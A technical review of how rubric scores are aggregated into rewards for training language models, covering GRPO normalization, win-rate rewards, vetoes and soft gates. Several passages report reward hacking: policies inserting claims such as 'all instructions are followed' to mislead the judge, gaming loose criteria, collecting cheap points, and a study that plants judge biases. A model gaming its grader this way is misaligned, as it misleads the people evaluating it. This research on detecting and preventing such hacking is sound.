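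It usually does matter, for two reasons, the first of which is chance. A model that uses tools or talks to a user over several turns can't fully predict what will happen, so it has to choose between gambles. Skalse and colleagues point out that knowing only the order of the rewards is then not enough. The only changes to the total reward that preserve every preference between gambles are multiplying it by a positive number and adding a constant, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

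The other reason is that training algorithms often stop short of the best policy. Skalse and colleagues suggest that it may therefore be prudent to preserve the order of all policies, not just which one is best. This seems right for language models. The same parameters produce the answers to every prompt, so an update that turns a 3 into a 5 on one prompt may turn a 3 into a 1 on another. Whether that update is an improvement depends on how the gap between 3 and 5 compares with the gap between 1 and 3.

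### When the size of the unit matters

Many training methods subtract a penalty from the reward when the policy drifts from the original model. The usual penalty is a coefficient β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the original ones. In the standard version, the best policy is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)

where π₀(y) is the original model's probability of answer y and r(y) is its reward. Training therefore multiplies the odds of A against B by exp((r_A − r_B)/β). With β = 1 and totals of 12 and 11, this factor is about 2.7. If the developer first rescales the totals to run from 0 to 1, they become 0.75 and 0.67, and the factor falls to 1.09. Adding a constant to every reward on a prompt still changes nothing. A developer can make up for a change of unit by adjusting β, but no value of β can correct uneven spacing.

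Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, show how much the spacing between rewards can matter when their order is fixed. They study rewards learned from human preferences with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer answer i to answer j is σ(rᵢ − rⱼ). Suppose people prefer one answer to a good reference answer 99% of the time, and a second answer to the same reference 99.9% of the time. A reader might hardly notice the difference between two such good answers, but their rewards differ by 2.3, so with β = 1 training multiplies the odds of producing the second rather than the first by ten.

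Wang and colleagues instead use the logarithm of the probability of beating the reference answer. This keeps the order and reduces the factor from 10 to 1.01. In their experiments on helpfulness and harmlessness, it gave better win rates for a given amount of drift. The method needs a reference answer because Bradley–Terry rewards have no fixed zero, and the effect of a curved transformation depends on where the zero is. For helpfulness, the researchers set the zero at the estimated 85th percentile of the rewards of 64 sampled answers.

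### What GRPO's normalization removes

In symbols, the GRPO advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / (standard deviation)

If every reward r becomes cr + d, with c positive, the mean becomes c × mean + d and the standard deviation is multiplied by c. Subtracting the mean cancels d, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels c, so the advantages stay the same. Scoring a prompt out of 25 points or from 0 to 1 therefore makes no difference.

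Other recodings do make a difference. Suppose a group contains three answers, rated 1, 3 and 5:

| Values of 1, 3 and 5 | Advantage of the 1 | Advantage of the 3 | Advantage of the 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 5 | −1.22 | 0 | 1.22 |
| 0, 5, 9 | −1.27 | 0.09 | 1.18 |
| 0, 5, 12 | −1.15 | −0.14 | 1.29 |

The changes are small, but training gives the middle answer no push under the first coding, pushes it up under the second and pushes it down under the third. The direction depends on whether a 3 is worth more than the average of a 1 and a 5, as did the choice between the steady and the erratic policy.

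The spacing between totals matters only in groups of three or more. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) shows that with groups of two, GRPO uses only the order of the totals. As groups get very large, the objective approaches the expected reward divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. The spacing therefore matters in groups of 16 or 32, as in the rubric experiments by Gunjal and Bhattarai and their colleagues.

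With the unit removed, a group whose totals run from 0.80 to 0.82 gets pushes as large as one whose totals run from 0.2 to 0.9 in the same pattern, even if the first group's differences are trivial or come from the judge's noise. The drift penalty may offer little protection. Vojnovic and Yun suggest that at a coefficient of 0.04, the default they cite from Hugging Face's TRL training library, the reward may largely override the original model's preferences. Some versions of GRPO keep the unit by subtracting the group's mean without dividing by the standard deviation. Large differences then count for more, but the developer has to choose the scale of the total carefully.

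The requirements differ as follows:

| Use of the total | Changes that make no difference |
|---|---|
| Picking the best of several answers | Any change that keeps the order within each prompt |
| GRPO with groups of two | Any change that keeps the order within each prompt |
| GRPO with larger groups | A separate positive multiplier and constant for each prompt |
| Comparing two policies' average totals | One positive multiplier for all prompts, a separate constant for each |
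| Expected reward minus a drift penalty | A separate constant for each prompt |

### Rewards from win rates

If a judge's scores show only the order of the answers, a developer can compute the reward from that order. In Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues' *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), the judge compares two answers at a time and picks the better one on a single criterion. An answer's reward for that criterion is its win rate, the share of the other answers in the group that it beats. If the judge ranks eight answers consistently, the best gets 1, the next 6/7, and so on down to 0. Recoding the judge's scores doesn't change these rewards as long as the order stays the same.

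The final reward is a weighted average of the win rates. In the writing experiments, training starts with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps. The newest criterion gets half the weight, and the earlier ones share the rest equally. The judge is a frozen copy of the model from before training.

To separate the effect of comparisons from that of adding criteria gradually, Motwani and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to write fiction with each combination:

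| Reward | Criteria | Win rate against untrained model (FictionBench) | Rubric score (Creative Writing Bench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | All at once | 57.5% | 48.5 |
| Comparisons | All at once | 69.6% | 47.6 |
| Scores | Added gradually | 55.7% | 49.8 |
| Comparisons | Added gradually | 73.9% | 50.1 |

Training on comparisons raised the win rate by 12 to 18 percentage points but hardly changed the rubric score. On a third writing benchmark, which also uses rubric scores, it added 1.3 to 1.7 points out of 100. The rubrics may miss real improvements that a reader would notice, or training on comparisons may mainly suit benchmarks that use comparisons. Professional annotators preferred the fully trained model's stories to the untrained model's 70.5% of the time, but didn't compare them with stories from a model trained on scores.

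On HealthBench, comparisons helped much less. When criteria were added gradually, training improved on the untrained model by 14.6% with comparisons and 13.4% with scores. Motwani and colleagues attribute the smaller benefit to HealthBench's criteria being easier to verify than those for fiction. If a judge can already check whether an answer lists a drug's side effects, seeing a second answer helps little.

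### What win rates leave out

A win rate doesn't measure the size of a win. Eight answers that differ only in polish get the same rewards, from 0 to 1, as eight answers that range from excellent to dangerous. With equal weights, a narrow win on clarity also offsets a disastrous loss on accuracy. In a group of only A and B, A wins on two of the three dimensions and gets a reward of 0.67, while B gets 0.33, however serious A's errors are.

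Win rates also imply an attitude to risk. When the steady policy that always scores a 3 is compared with the erratic one that scores a 1 or a 5 with equal chance, each wins half the time, however the scores are recoded. If the erratic policy's chance of a 5 rises to 60%, it wins 60% of the comparisons, even if answers rated 1 could kill a patient. So a developer who uses win rates no longer has to choose the spacing between scores, but also can't decide how much a bad answer should count.

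Each answer's reward also depends on the other answers in the group. When the judge ranks the answers consistently on each criterion, the average win rate is the Borda count rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so it violates the same condition of Arrow's theorem. In the earlier example, adding two answers worse than B on every dimension leaves A at 0.67 but raises B from 0.33 to 0.78. A win rate also can't show whether the policy is improving, because the average within a group is always one half.

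Developers still need weights to combine the criteria. In Motwani and colleagues' method, the weights depend partly on the order in which criteria enter training, since the first criterion has all the weight for the first 100 steps. The final win rates on FictionBench for three orderings were 73.9%, 79.6% and 81.0%, though some of that spread may be chance.

Comparing answers in pairs also takes more judgments than assessing each one separately. Eight answers form 28 pairs, so a 13-criterion rubric requires 364 comparisons per prompt, against 104 separate verdicts. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a paper about training software agents, reduces the 28 comparisons to 20 by pairing answers in rounds, as in a chess tournament.

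One could keep some information about magnitude by averaging how strongly a judge prefers an answer to each of the others. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this with a preference model that scores pairs on several dimensions. The method normalizes the scores on each dimension within the group before weighting them, and with a single dimension it reduces to ordinary GRPO. But the spacing between preference strengths then needs its own justification.

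### Bradley–Terry scores for each criterion

RLVR², another method from 2026, is meant to recover a numerical scale from comparisons. As Fan and colleagues describe it, the method turns the judge's scores on each criterion into wins, ties and losses between answers. It then fits a Bradley–Terry utility to each answer for that criterion and averages each answer's utilities across criteria.

Skalse and colleagues prove that error-free comparisons reveal little beyond the order of the rewards. Comparisons with errors can also reveal the sizes of the gaps between rewards, provided that errors become rarer as the gap grows in exactly the way the model assumes. If people prefer one answer to another 73% of the time, the gap is 1 logit. But if a program derives every win from one set of scores, the better-scored answer wins every time, and no finite gap fits best, because a larger one always fits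 better.

A common solution is to penalize large utilities, as *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* does, but the penalty affects the gaps between them. Suppose one answer beats another once, and the fit subtracts λ/2 times the sum of the squared utilities from the log-likelihood. The gap is about 2.1 with λ = 0.1 and 3.9 with λ = 0.01, however large the difference in quality. With three answers in a clear order, the method puts equal steps between ranks instead of between ratings. The middle utility falls exactly halfway between the other two, so ratings of 1, 2 and 5 produce the same utilities as 1, 4 and 5.

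Fan and colleagues tested RLVR² with the same ranking tests they used for clipping. The table shows the share of groups ranked entirely correctly by RLVR² and by a plain average of the judge's raw scores.

| Judge | Dataset | Raw scores | RLVR² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | PointRubric | 75.30% | 65.95% |
| Mistral-7B | RubricHub-6 | 14.87% | 13.81% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | PointRubric | 84.89% | 84.65% |
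| Qwen3.6-27B | RubricHub-6 | 36.99% | 38.76% |

With the weaker judge, discarding the magnitudes made the results worse, probably because the magnitudes carried information about the judge's confidence. If two answers both satisfy a criterion and score 12.1 and 11.9, the difference is likely to be noise, but a method that uses only order may count it as a win. With the stronger judge, the two methods performed about equally well on these datasets. Fan and colleagues did not train with RLVR² as a reward, so their results for it cover only its rankings.

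### Comparing whole answers

A developer could avoid weights by asking which of two answers is better overall, because the person or model comparing them then decides how to trade one quality against another. *Open Rubric System* (2026) uses a rubric to guide pairwise comparisons instead of scoring each answer separately. But an overall verdict gives little information about any single criterion. Motwani and colleagues calculate that, with K equally weighted criteria and close comparisons, it provides about 1/K² as much information about a criterion as a direct comparison on that criterion does, or about one hundredth as much when there are ten criteria.

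*JudgmentBench* tested overall comparisons against rubric scores with 51 practising lawyers and 30 legal tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the answers, following instructions to make them excellent, good or intermediate. For each task, a lawyer either scored three answers with an expert-written rubric or compared them in pairs.

Comparisons recovered the intended order much better than rubric totals did. After the researchers pooled the lawyers' judgments on each task, the average rank correlation with the intended order was 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubric totals. Individual comparisons favoured the better answer 66.9% of the time, against 54.2% for pairs of rubric scores, with ties counting as half. The median comparison took 1.92 minutes, and the median rubric score took 4.73. In about three-quarters of the comparisons between quality levels, both answers received the same points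 on a given criterion, so reweighting the criteria could not have helped much.

But the excellent answers were also longer in 99.3% of the pairs. In a follow-up, the researchers had the model rewrite the weaker answers to be longer than the excellent ones, and asked some of the same lawyers to judge again. The excellent answers' win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. If being longer helps as much as being shorter hurts, their win rate at equal length would have been about 57%.

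Some of the preference for length may be justified, because careful legal analysis often takes more words, and the rewriting may have improved the weaker answers. Still, the follow-up makes the 0.908 much weaker evidence that lawyers were recognizing quality. The main experiment also raised or lowered six aspects of quality together, so it did not test how well either method handles an answer that is strong on one aspect and weak on another.

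The researchers didn't train a model on either kind of judgment. If a developer trained a policy on comparisons like these, the policy could probably win more of them by writing longer answers, whether or not the extra text was useful.

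## Aggregation rules that do and do not let strengths offset failures

Decision analysts call a rule compensatory if a high score on one criterion can make up for a low score on another. Under a compensatory rule such as a weighted sum, the weight on accuracy determines how many points of clarity make up for an inaccurate answer. Whether clarity should make up for inaccuracy at all is a separate question, and someone who writes medical rubrics may want to rule that out for some errors. Under a non-compensatory rule, some failures count against an answer no matter how well it does on other criteria.

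### Seven rules for the same ratings

In the running example, answer A has ratings of 2 for accuracy, 5 for completeness and 5 for clarity, and answer B has 4, 4 and 3. The winner depends on the rule:

| Rule | A | B | Winner | Information the ratings must carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum (equal weights) | 12 | 11 | A | Equal steps in a common unit |
| Geometric mean | 3.68 | 3.63 | A | A true zero and meaningful ratios on each dimension |
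| Minimum | 2 | 3 | B | Levels that mean the same on every dimension |
| All-or-nothing (every rating at least 3) | Fail | Pass | B | A pass mark on each dimension |
| Veto (0 if accuracy is below 3, otherwise the sum) | 0 | 11 | B | A pass mark for accuracy, plus everything the sum needs |
| Priority ordering (accuracy first) | 2 | 4 | B | Order on each dimension |
| Outranking | – | – | Neither | Order, voting weights and a limit on large deficits |

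The geometric mean multiplies the three ratings and takes the cube root. A wins, with a product of 50 to B's 48. Doubling every clarity rating would double both products and leave A ahead, so this rule doesn't need a common unit, but it does need a true zero. If the levels run from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5, the products become 16 and 18, and B wins. A developer who uses a geometric mean therefore has to decide which level of accuracy has zero value.

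Taking the minimum score uses only the order of the levels within each criterion, but it also requires levels to be comparable across criteria. If two answers written for patients have lowest scores of 2 for accuracy (answer A) and 3 for clarity (answer B), the minimum ranks B higher. But if a 2 for accuracy means a few small errors and a 3 for clarity means that most patients would get lost, B's weakest point may be worse than A's.

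All-or-nothing rules and vetoes avoid that comparison because a developer can set each pass mark separately, but the result then depends on those marks. An all-or-nothing rule that requires a 2 on each dimension passes both answers, while one that requires a 4 fails both, A on accuracy and B on clarity. If each criterion is scored 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the minimum, the geometric mean and the all-or-nothing rule all give the same result.

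Priority ordering compares answers on the most important dimension and uses the next one only to break ties. It requires only an order on each dimension, but an answer rated 5, 1 and 1 beats one rated 4, 5 and 5.

The operations researcher Bernard Roy developed outranking methods in the 1960s. One answer outranks another if it is at least as good on dimensions that hold enough of the voting weight and is not too far behind on any other. Suppose outranking requires two-thirds of the weight, and a two-point deficit on accuracy rules it out. If A has two-thirds of the weight but is two points behind on accuracy, and B has only one-third of the weight, neither outranks the other, which seems reasonable for such a close pair. But GRPO requires a number for each answer, and outranking can leave pairs unranked or produce cycles.

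### The Human Development Index

In 2010, the United Nations Development Programme switched its Human Development Index from an arithmetic mean to a geometric mean. The index combines a country's life expectancy, education and income, each converted to a scale from 0 to 1. A country scoring 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 has the same arithmetic mean as one scoring 0.7 on all three. Their geometric means are 0.62 and 0.70, so the new rule ranks the balanced country higher.

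The change made the zero points more important, because adding a constant to every country's score on one component can change the order of their geometric means but not the order of their arithmetic means. In 2010, zero stood for a life expectancy of 20 years and an annual income of $163 per person.

The change also altered how much one score must rise to offset a fall in another. Under an equally weighted geometric mean, a 1% rise in one score offsets roughly a 1% fall in another. Suppose a poor country scores 0.40 for life expectancy and 0.10 for income, and its life expectancy score falls to 0.36. To compensate, its income score would have to rise by 0.04 under the old average, but by only about 0.011 under the geometric mean. The economist Martin Ravallion objected in *Troubling Tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2012) that a poor country with falling life expectancy could improve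 its index with even slow economic growth.

If rubric scores are combined with a geometric mean, an answer rated 4 for accuracy, 4 for completeness and 1 for clarity ties with an answer rated 2, 4 and 2, because both sets of scores multiply to 16. A plain sum ranks the more accurate answer higher, by 9 to 8. The geometric mean is most sensitive to the dimension with the lowest score, which may not be the one where failures do the most harm.

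### When a weighted sum works as a veto

A weighted sum of pass/fail verdicts can sometimes act as a veto. Let W be the total weight, T the pass mark and wᵢ the weight of criterion i. The best answer that fails criterion i passes everything else and scores W − wᵢ. Failing criterion i therefore always fails the answer only if

W − wᵢ < T

In the bicarbonate rubric, the total weight is 5.3 and the correct dose has a weight of 1.0, so the pass mark must be above 4.3 to fail every answer that gets the dose wrong. A pass mark of 4.4 would fail any answer that misses either Essential criterion. But it would also fail an answer that meets both and misses one Important and one Optional criterion, because that answer scores 4.3.

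GRPO compares totals directly, without a pass mark, and a veto then requires far more weight. The worst answer that passes criterion i passes nothing else and scores wᵢ. It outranks the best answer that fails criterion i only if

wᵢ > W − wᵢ

A criterion has this kind of veto only if its weight exceeds the combined weight of all the others, so at most one criterion in a rubric can have it. The dose criterion would need a weight above 4.3. Gunjal and colleagues use rubrics of 7 to 20 criteria with weights between 0.3 and 1.0, so none of their criteria can have this veto.

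The HealthBench example about the hemophilia patient does meet it. Calling for emergency help changes the score by 20 points, and the other two criteria are worth 15 points together, so any answer that calls for help outranks any answer that doesn't.

A developer with several essential criteria could settle for the weaker guarantee that answers meeting all of them outrank answers missing any. This requires each essential criterion to outweigh all the non-essential ones combined. In the bicarbonate rubric, the weight on each Essential criterion would have to rise from 1.0 to more than 3.3.

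A sum can also reproduce a full priority ordering of pass/fail criteria if each weight exceeds the sum of all the smaller ones, as in 1, 2, 4, 8. With 20 criteria and weights that double this way, the largest weight would be 524,288 times the smallest.

Heavy weights work less well on five-point ratings because a weight that makes the step from 1 to 2 on accuracy decisive also makes the step from 4 to 5 decisive. A developer needs a threshold to rule out serious inaccuracy without letting small differences in accuracy decide the outcome.

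### Passing every part of an exam

Professional exams use both kinds of rule. Candidates for the US certified public accountant's licence must pass each section of the exam, a requirement that test designers call a conjunctive rule. The Uniform Bar Examination, which many US states have used to license lawyers, adds weighted scores from three parts, so a high score on one part can make up for a low score on another.

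A conjunctive rule, which requires a pass on every part, makes measurement error more likely to fail a qualified candidate. Suppose a candidate's true ability is one standard error above the pass mark on each of four parts. The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in one part's score. If the errors are independent and follow bell curves, the candidate has a 16% chance of failing any given part and a 50% chance of failing at least one. If the exam averages the four parts instead, the errors partly cancel and the standard error halves. The candidate's true ability is then two standard errors above the pass mark, and the candidate fails only about 2% of the time.

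Averaging has a different problem, because it can pass candidates who are weak in one part. A candidate who is excellent on three parts and one standard error below the pass mark on the fourth will almost always pass on the average, but has only a 16% chance of passing all four. Allowing one retake of a failed part helps competent candidates who fail by chance, but it also raises this candidate's chance to 29%. So a conjunctive rule makes sense if incompetence in one part should disqualify someone, but is wasteful if the parts are four measurements of the same skill.

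LLM judges also make errors. Suppose a judge wrongly fails 5% of the criteria that an answer meets, with each error independent of the others. Under an all-or-nothing rule, a perfect answer has a 70% chance of passing a seven-criterion rubric and a 36% chance of passing one with 20 criteria. Under an equally weighted sum, the same errors lower its score by 5% on average. With a veto on a single criterion, the judge has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting the answer. Strict rules therefore work best when they cover only a few criteria that the judge can check reliably.

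### All-or-nothing rewards

*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared strict and partial rewards while training Llama 4 Maverick to follow instructions. Its benchmark has 1,645 conversations with expert-written criteria and counts a response as successful only if it meets every criterion. The table shows the percentage of successful responses.

| Reward | Complex instructions | Instructions from earlier turns | System prompts | Average |
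|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 60.7 | 51.0 | 42.4 | 51.4 |
| All-or-nothing | 66.4 | 56.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 |
| Share of criteria met | 49.8 | 64.4 | 46.5 | 53.6 |
| Half of each | 55.7 | 53.3 | 49.5 | 52.8 |

The all-or-nothing reward did best overall, but it is also the benchmark's measure of success, which gives it an advantage. The partial reward won by 8 points on instructions from earlier turns but made the model worse at complex instructions. He and colleagues report an average of 55.7 for the mixed reward, between the other two. However, its three category scores average 52.8, slightly below the partial reward's average, so either the reported average or one of the category scores is wrong.

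He and colleagues suggest that the partial reward may be noisier because the judge sometimes misjudges individual criteria. But the all-or-nothing reward depends on the same verdicts, and one wrong verdict can change it from 1 to 0. They also suggest, more convincingly, that a strict reward encourages the policy to meet all the criteria instead of only some.

Training with a partial reward can also produce more responses that meet every criterion. In the *Autorubric* training run, which used a partial reward on prompts from the same benchmark's complex-instruction category, the number of validation responses that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30 out of 81, while average length fell by a third. The researchers chose the checkpoint on the same validation prompts, so the gain may be somewhat inflated, but it is in the opposite direction from He and colleagues' result in this category.

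The main drawback of an all-or-nothing reward is that it often provides no training signal for GRPO. If a policy passes each criterion independently 80% of the time, it meets all seven criteria of a short rubric 21% of the time, so a group of 16 answers almost always contains at least one success. With 20 criteria, only about 1% of answers meet them all, and 83% of groups contain no success. Every answer in those groups gets 0, whether it missed one criterion or fifteen. An all-or-nothing reward is therefore more practical for short rubrics and for policies that already do well.

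Developers can apply the strict rule to only part of a rubric. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* groups related criteria into items that pass only if all their criteria hold, and takes the weighted average of the items.

### Vetoes against loopholes

A veto can also stop a policy from exploiting a badly written criterion. In early training runs by He and colleagues, the model began adding claims such as "all instructions are followed" to its responses, which misled the judge. The researchers added two criteria to every rubric, one against such claims and one against cut-off responses. Because their reward was all-or-nothing, a response that failed either criterion earned no reward.

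Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, add vetoes while training is under way. At each step, a judge compares the policy's highest-scoring answer with a good answer that GPT-4.1 wrote in advance. If the policy has found a loophole, the judge rewrites the criterion or adds a constraint against the trick. One prompt asked for a sports broadcast script, but the rubric required only "a script", and the policy returned Python code. The judge added a constraint requiring a broadcast script. The reward is

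R = (share of criteria met) × (product of the constraint verdicts)

so violating any constraint makes it 0.

To test the veto, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base with the same procedure but averaged the constraints with the other criteria. The veto version did better on all three benchmarks, scoring 5.3 against 3.4 on Arena-Hard, 82.9 against 80.8 on InfoBench, and 2.91 against 2.80 on a FollowBench measure of how many successive constraints a model can satisfy. This is fairly direct evidence that the veto helps, but the two runs probably didn't end up with identical constraints, since the judge writes them in response to what each policy does.

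A veto also makes a bad constraint more harmful. Human reviewers agreed with the judge's decisions about loopholes 99.1% of the time when it had a GPT-4.1 answer for comparison, but only 67.1% of the time when it didn't. The policy trained without the comparison answer scored 77.4 on InfoBench, below the 81.2 from ordinary rubric training, although it still did better on Arena-Hard.

Other systems, for models that answer questions about images, combine vetoes with partial credit. *V-Rubrics* (2026) removes all credit for the final answer and the positive criteria when the judge confirms a Pitfall violation. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides criteria into essential and additional ones and scores each from 0 to 1. The reward is a weighted sum, but it drops to 0 if any essential criterion scores below 0.5 or if two or more essential criteria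 score at least 0.5 but less than 1.

These thresholds can produce odd results. An answer with one essential criterion at 0.5 and the rest at 1 keeps its reward, while an answer with two at 0.9 gets a reward of 0. Yu and colleagues also rescale scores within each group before applying the thresholds, so whether an answer is vetoed can depend on the other answers in its group. Suppose three answers score 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0 on an essential criterion, and the rescaling threshold is 0.5. The scores become 0, 0.33 and 1, so the answer that scored 0.6 gets a reward of 0. Without the 0.4 answer in the group, the 0.6 becomes 0.5 and that answer isn't vetoed.

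With each of three training sets, Yu and colleagues' method had a higher average score across 15 benchmarks than training only on whether the final answer was correct (77.7 against 76.4, 78.1 against 76.4, and 78.2 against 77.4). The method also changed the criteria and how the judge checked them, so these results can't show how much the veto contributed.

A veto and a dominant weight differ most when every answer in a group fails the critical criterion. With a dominant weight, all the answers lose the same amount, and GRPO reinforces whichever one does best on the other criteria. If all 16 answers tell the bleeding patient to wait until morning, training favours the clearest one. A veto gives them all 0, so the group has no effect on the policy. This avoids reinforcing a dangerous answer, but a policy that never meets the criterion can't learn to meet it from the veto. It would need examples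 of good answers or partial credit for progress on that criterion.

### Credit that depends on other criteria

A veto on the whole answer is too broad when a failure undermines only some of the other criteria. In an earlier example, citations improved an answer only if its claims were true, and no fixed weights could express this. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* calls it "false credit propagation" when a reward or penalty counts even though the condition it depends on doesn't hold. For example, a rubric might penalize a missing medical disclaimer in an answer that gives no medical advice.

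The method's first step is to have a language model draw a graph showing which criteria depend on which. When a criterion has one prerequisite, its adjusted score is

q = p × [r + (1 − r)λ]

Here p is the judge's score for the criterion and r is the adjusted score of the prerequisite, both from 0 to 1. The constant λ is the share of the score that remains if the prerequisite fails. It is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one and 0 for a condition that determines whether the criterion applies. The reward is the weighted sum of the adjusted scores. If the judge is certain that an answer cites sources but gives a 10% chance that its claims are true, the citation criterion counts for 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28 of its weight.

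A hard gate would instead give full credit if the prerequisite passes and none if it fails. With a cut-off at 0.5, raising the judge's confidence in the claims from 0.49 to 0.51 would raise the citation credit from 0 to 1. Under the soft rule, the credit rises only from 0.59 to 0.61, so small judging errors have little effect on it.

The researchers trained two models three times with each rule and averaged their scores over benchmarks in medicine, writing and law:

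| Policy | Plain sum | Hard gate | Soft rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 66.4 | 64.0 | 72.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 66.6 | 64.1 | 73.9 |

The hard gate did worse than ignoring the dependencies altogether. In 300 human-labelled cases, it kept 23% of the credit legitimately earned on dependent criteria, compared with 65% for the soft rule.

Training with the soft rule also did better on measures not based on that rule. It averaged 61.5 under HealthBench's official scoring, which adds points, against 55.2 for training on the plain sum. In a blind comparison of 250 pairs of answers, human raters preferred the soft rule's answers in 72.9% of the cases where they had a preference. The particular dependencies also matter. With a randomly rewired graph, the Qwen model scored 55.8 on a HealthBench subset, slightly below the 56.7 it scored with the plain sum.

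Rewriting the criteria gives part of the benefit without a new aggregation rule. The researchers added each prerequisite to the text of the criteria that depend on it, much like replacing "cites sources" with "supports its true claims with sources". Averaged over both models, this raised the plain sum's score from 66.5 to 70.2, compared with 73.3 for the soft rule. A developer could try this first because it needs no changes to the training code.

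Prerequisites limit compensation only between criteria that the graph links. If the graph does not link dose to clarity, clear writing still offsets a wrong dose, as in an ordinary sum.

### A soft version of "and"

An older method transforms the scores so that adding them works more like requiring every quality at once. Wang and colleagues compute a transformed reward for each quality, the logarithm of the probability that an answer beats a reference answer, and sum these rewards. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the sum ranks answers by the probability that they are good in every respect.

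In their example, one answer has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each of two qualities, and another has chances of 45% and 99%. The ordinary Bradley–Terry rewards, which are log odds, add up to 4.39 for both answers. After the change, the first answer has a joint probability of 0.81 and the second 0.45, so the balanced answer wins.

The method still allows some compensation, but limits it. If an answer has a 45% chance on the first quality, no improvement on the second can raise its reward above 0.45. The reward also saturates, so further gains on an already good quality add almost nothing.

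Multiplying the probabilities assumes that, for a given answer, the judgments on different qualities are independent. Without this assumption, the balanced answer's joint probability could be anywhere from 0.80 to 0.90 and the other's from 0.44 to 0.45. The balanced answer ranks higher throughout these ranges, but the order of a closer pair might depend on the assumption. The transformed sum also beat the ordinary sum when the goal was to be both helpful and harmless. The ordinary sum usually produced models that did poorly on one of the two qualities.

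### A gate that made no difference

Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026), in *When the Judge Should Not Decide*, tested a gated reward based on scoring each step of a model's reasoning on seven qualities. If logic and factual support both scored at least 0.5, the step's reward was a weighted average of all seven scores. Otherwise, it was the lower of the logic and factual support scores. Training with this reward didn't improve accuracy over plain GRPO.

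The experiment is weak evidence against gates in general. It used a single training run of a small model, and most of the comparisons had only two answers per group. The gate was also inside a larger sum, so failing it could not veto an answer. The sum gave 3 points for a correct final answer, 0.5 for the right format and at most 1 for the average step. A correct, well-formatted answer with bad reasoning still scored at least 3.5, and a wrong answer with perfect reasoning scored at most 1.5.

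Zhang and colleagues had more success when they used a non-compensatory rule to choose among finished answers. For factual questions, the rule keeps the most common answer unless only the judge's favourite appears in the retrieved documents, in which case it picks the favourite. If neither appears, the rule can return a newly derived answer that does. On 300 questions, the rule gave 52 exact matches, against 47 for the judge's favourite and 46 for the most common answer. On a separate set of 30, it gave 8, against 3 and 6. The differences are small, and the other methods couldn't return a newly derived answer, so the document check may account for only part of the improvement.

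### Leaving the total to the judge

A developer can avoid choosing a formula by having the judge read the whole rubric and give a single overall score. Gunjal and colleagues tested this by giving GPT-4o-mini every criterion with its label, such as Essential or Optional, and having it rate the answer from 1 to 10. Policies trained on this rating did better overall than policies trained on the weighted sum. Gunjal and colleagues describe fixed sums as easier to control and interpret but potentially brittle.

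An overall score can handle cases that a sum gets wrong. The judge can give a low rating to an answer that contains a dangerous dose, however well it covers the rest, and can give no credit for citations that support a false claim. Overall scoring also needs only one call per answer. However, the comparison doesn't show that the judge combined the criteria better, because the weighted sum used separate pass/fail verdicts and hand-set weights, and the overall rating may have reflected aspects of quality that the rubric left out.

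The main objection to overall scoring is that it hides the aggregation rule. The judge might fail a response for a wrong dose on one prompt and take off two points for it on the next, and the ratings alone wouldn't show why. The developer also can't correct a bad trade-off by changing a weight. A rating from 1 to 10 is still ordinal, so the gaps between scores need the same justification as before.

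A developer can recover part of the hidden rule by experiment. They could take answers that meet every criterion, make three edited versions of each (one that fails a first criterion, one that fails a second, and one that fails both), and have the judge rate every version. If failing both lowers the rating by roughly the sum of the two separate drops, the judge is behaving like a weighted sum. If a wrong dose brings the rating down to 2 whether or not the rest is good, the judge is behaving like a veto. The developer should repeat the test on answers from later in training, because the policy may be writing answers for which the judge combines the criteria differently.

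## What models learn when trained on summed rubrics

A summed rubric gives a policy three main ways to gain reward without gaining quality, and each needs a different remedy.

### Wrong verdicts, missing criteria and cheap points

The judge can mark a criterion as met when the answer doesn't meet it. For example, a criterion might require three side effects with an explanation of each, and the judge might accept a list without explanations.

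The rubric can also leave out something that matters. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* edited an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Adding an unnecessary high-risk test raised the reward by only 0.3 points, because no criterion ruled the test out.

Finally, a model can make up for missing an important criterion by meeting easy ones. In the same experiment, deleting the key advice lowered the reward by 0.9 points, while naming a specific item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3. Paraphrasing the answers changed the reward by about one point, so deleting the key advice had about as much effect as rewording.

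A better judge corrects wrong verdicts but doesn't fill gaps in the rubric. A more complete rubric fills those gaps, but under a weighted sum, meeting several easy criteria can still make up for failing an important one.

It can be hard to tell from a single answer which of these has gone wrong. One trained policy's reply to an emergency first mentions calling 911 after 2,165 characters. If the rubric doesn't specify where this advice should appear, a judge could rightly give the reply credit for including it, even though the reply is bad. HealthBench's rubric for the hemophilia patient avoids this problem by requiring the call for help in the first one or two sentences.

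### Planting a bias in the judge

Real judges have several biases at once, and nobody can observe the true quality of an answer, so it is hard to prove that a policy has exploited a particular bias. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by planting known biases. They added 0.5 to an ordinary judge's score whenever an answer had a chosen feature: certain words, a blessing, self-praise, or a fixed format. They then trained Qwen3-4B on instruction-following and medical prompts with one planted bias per run.

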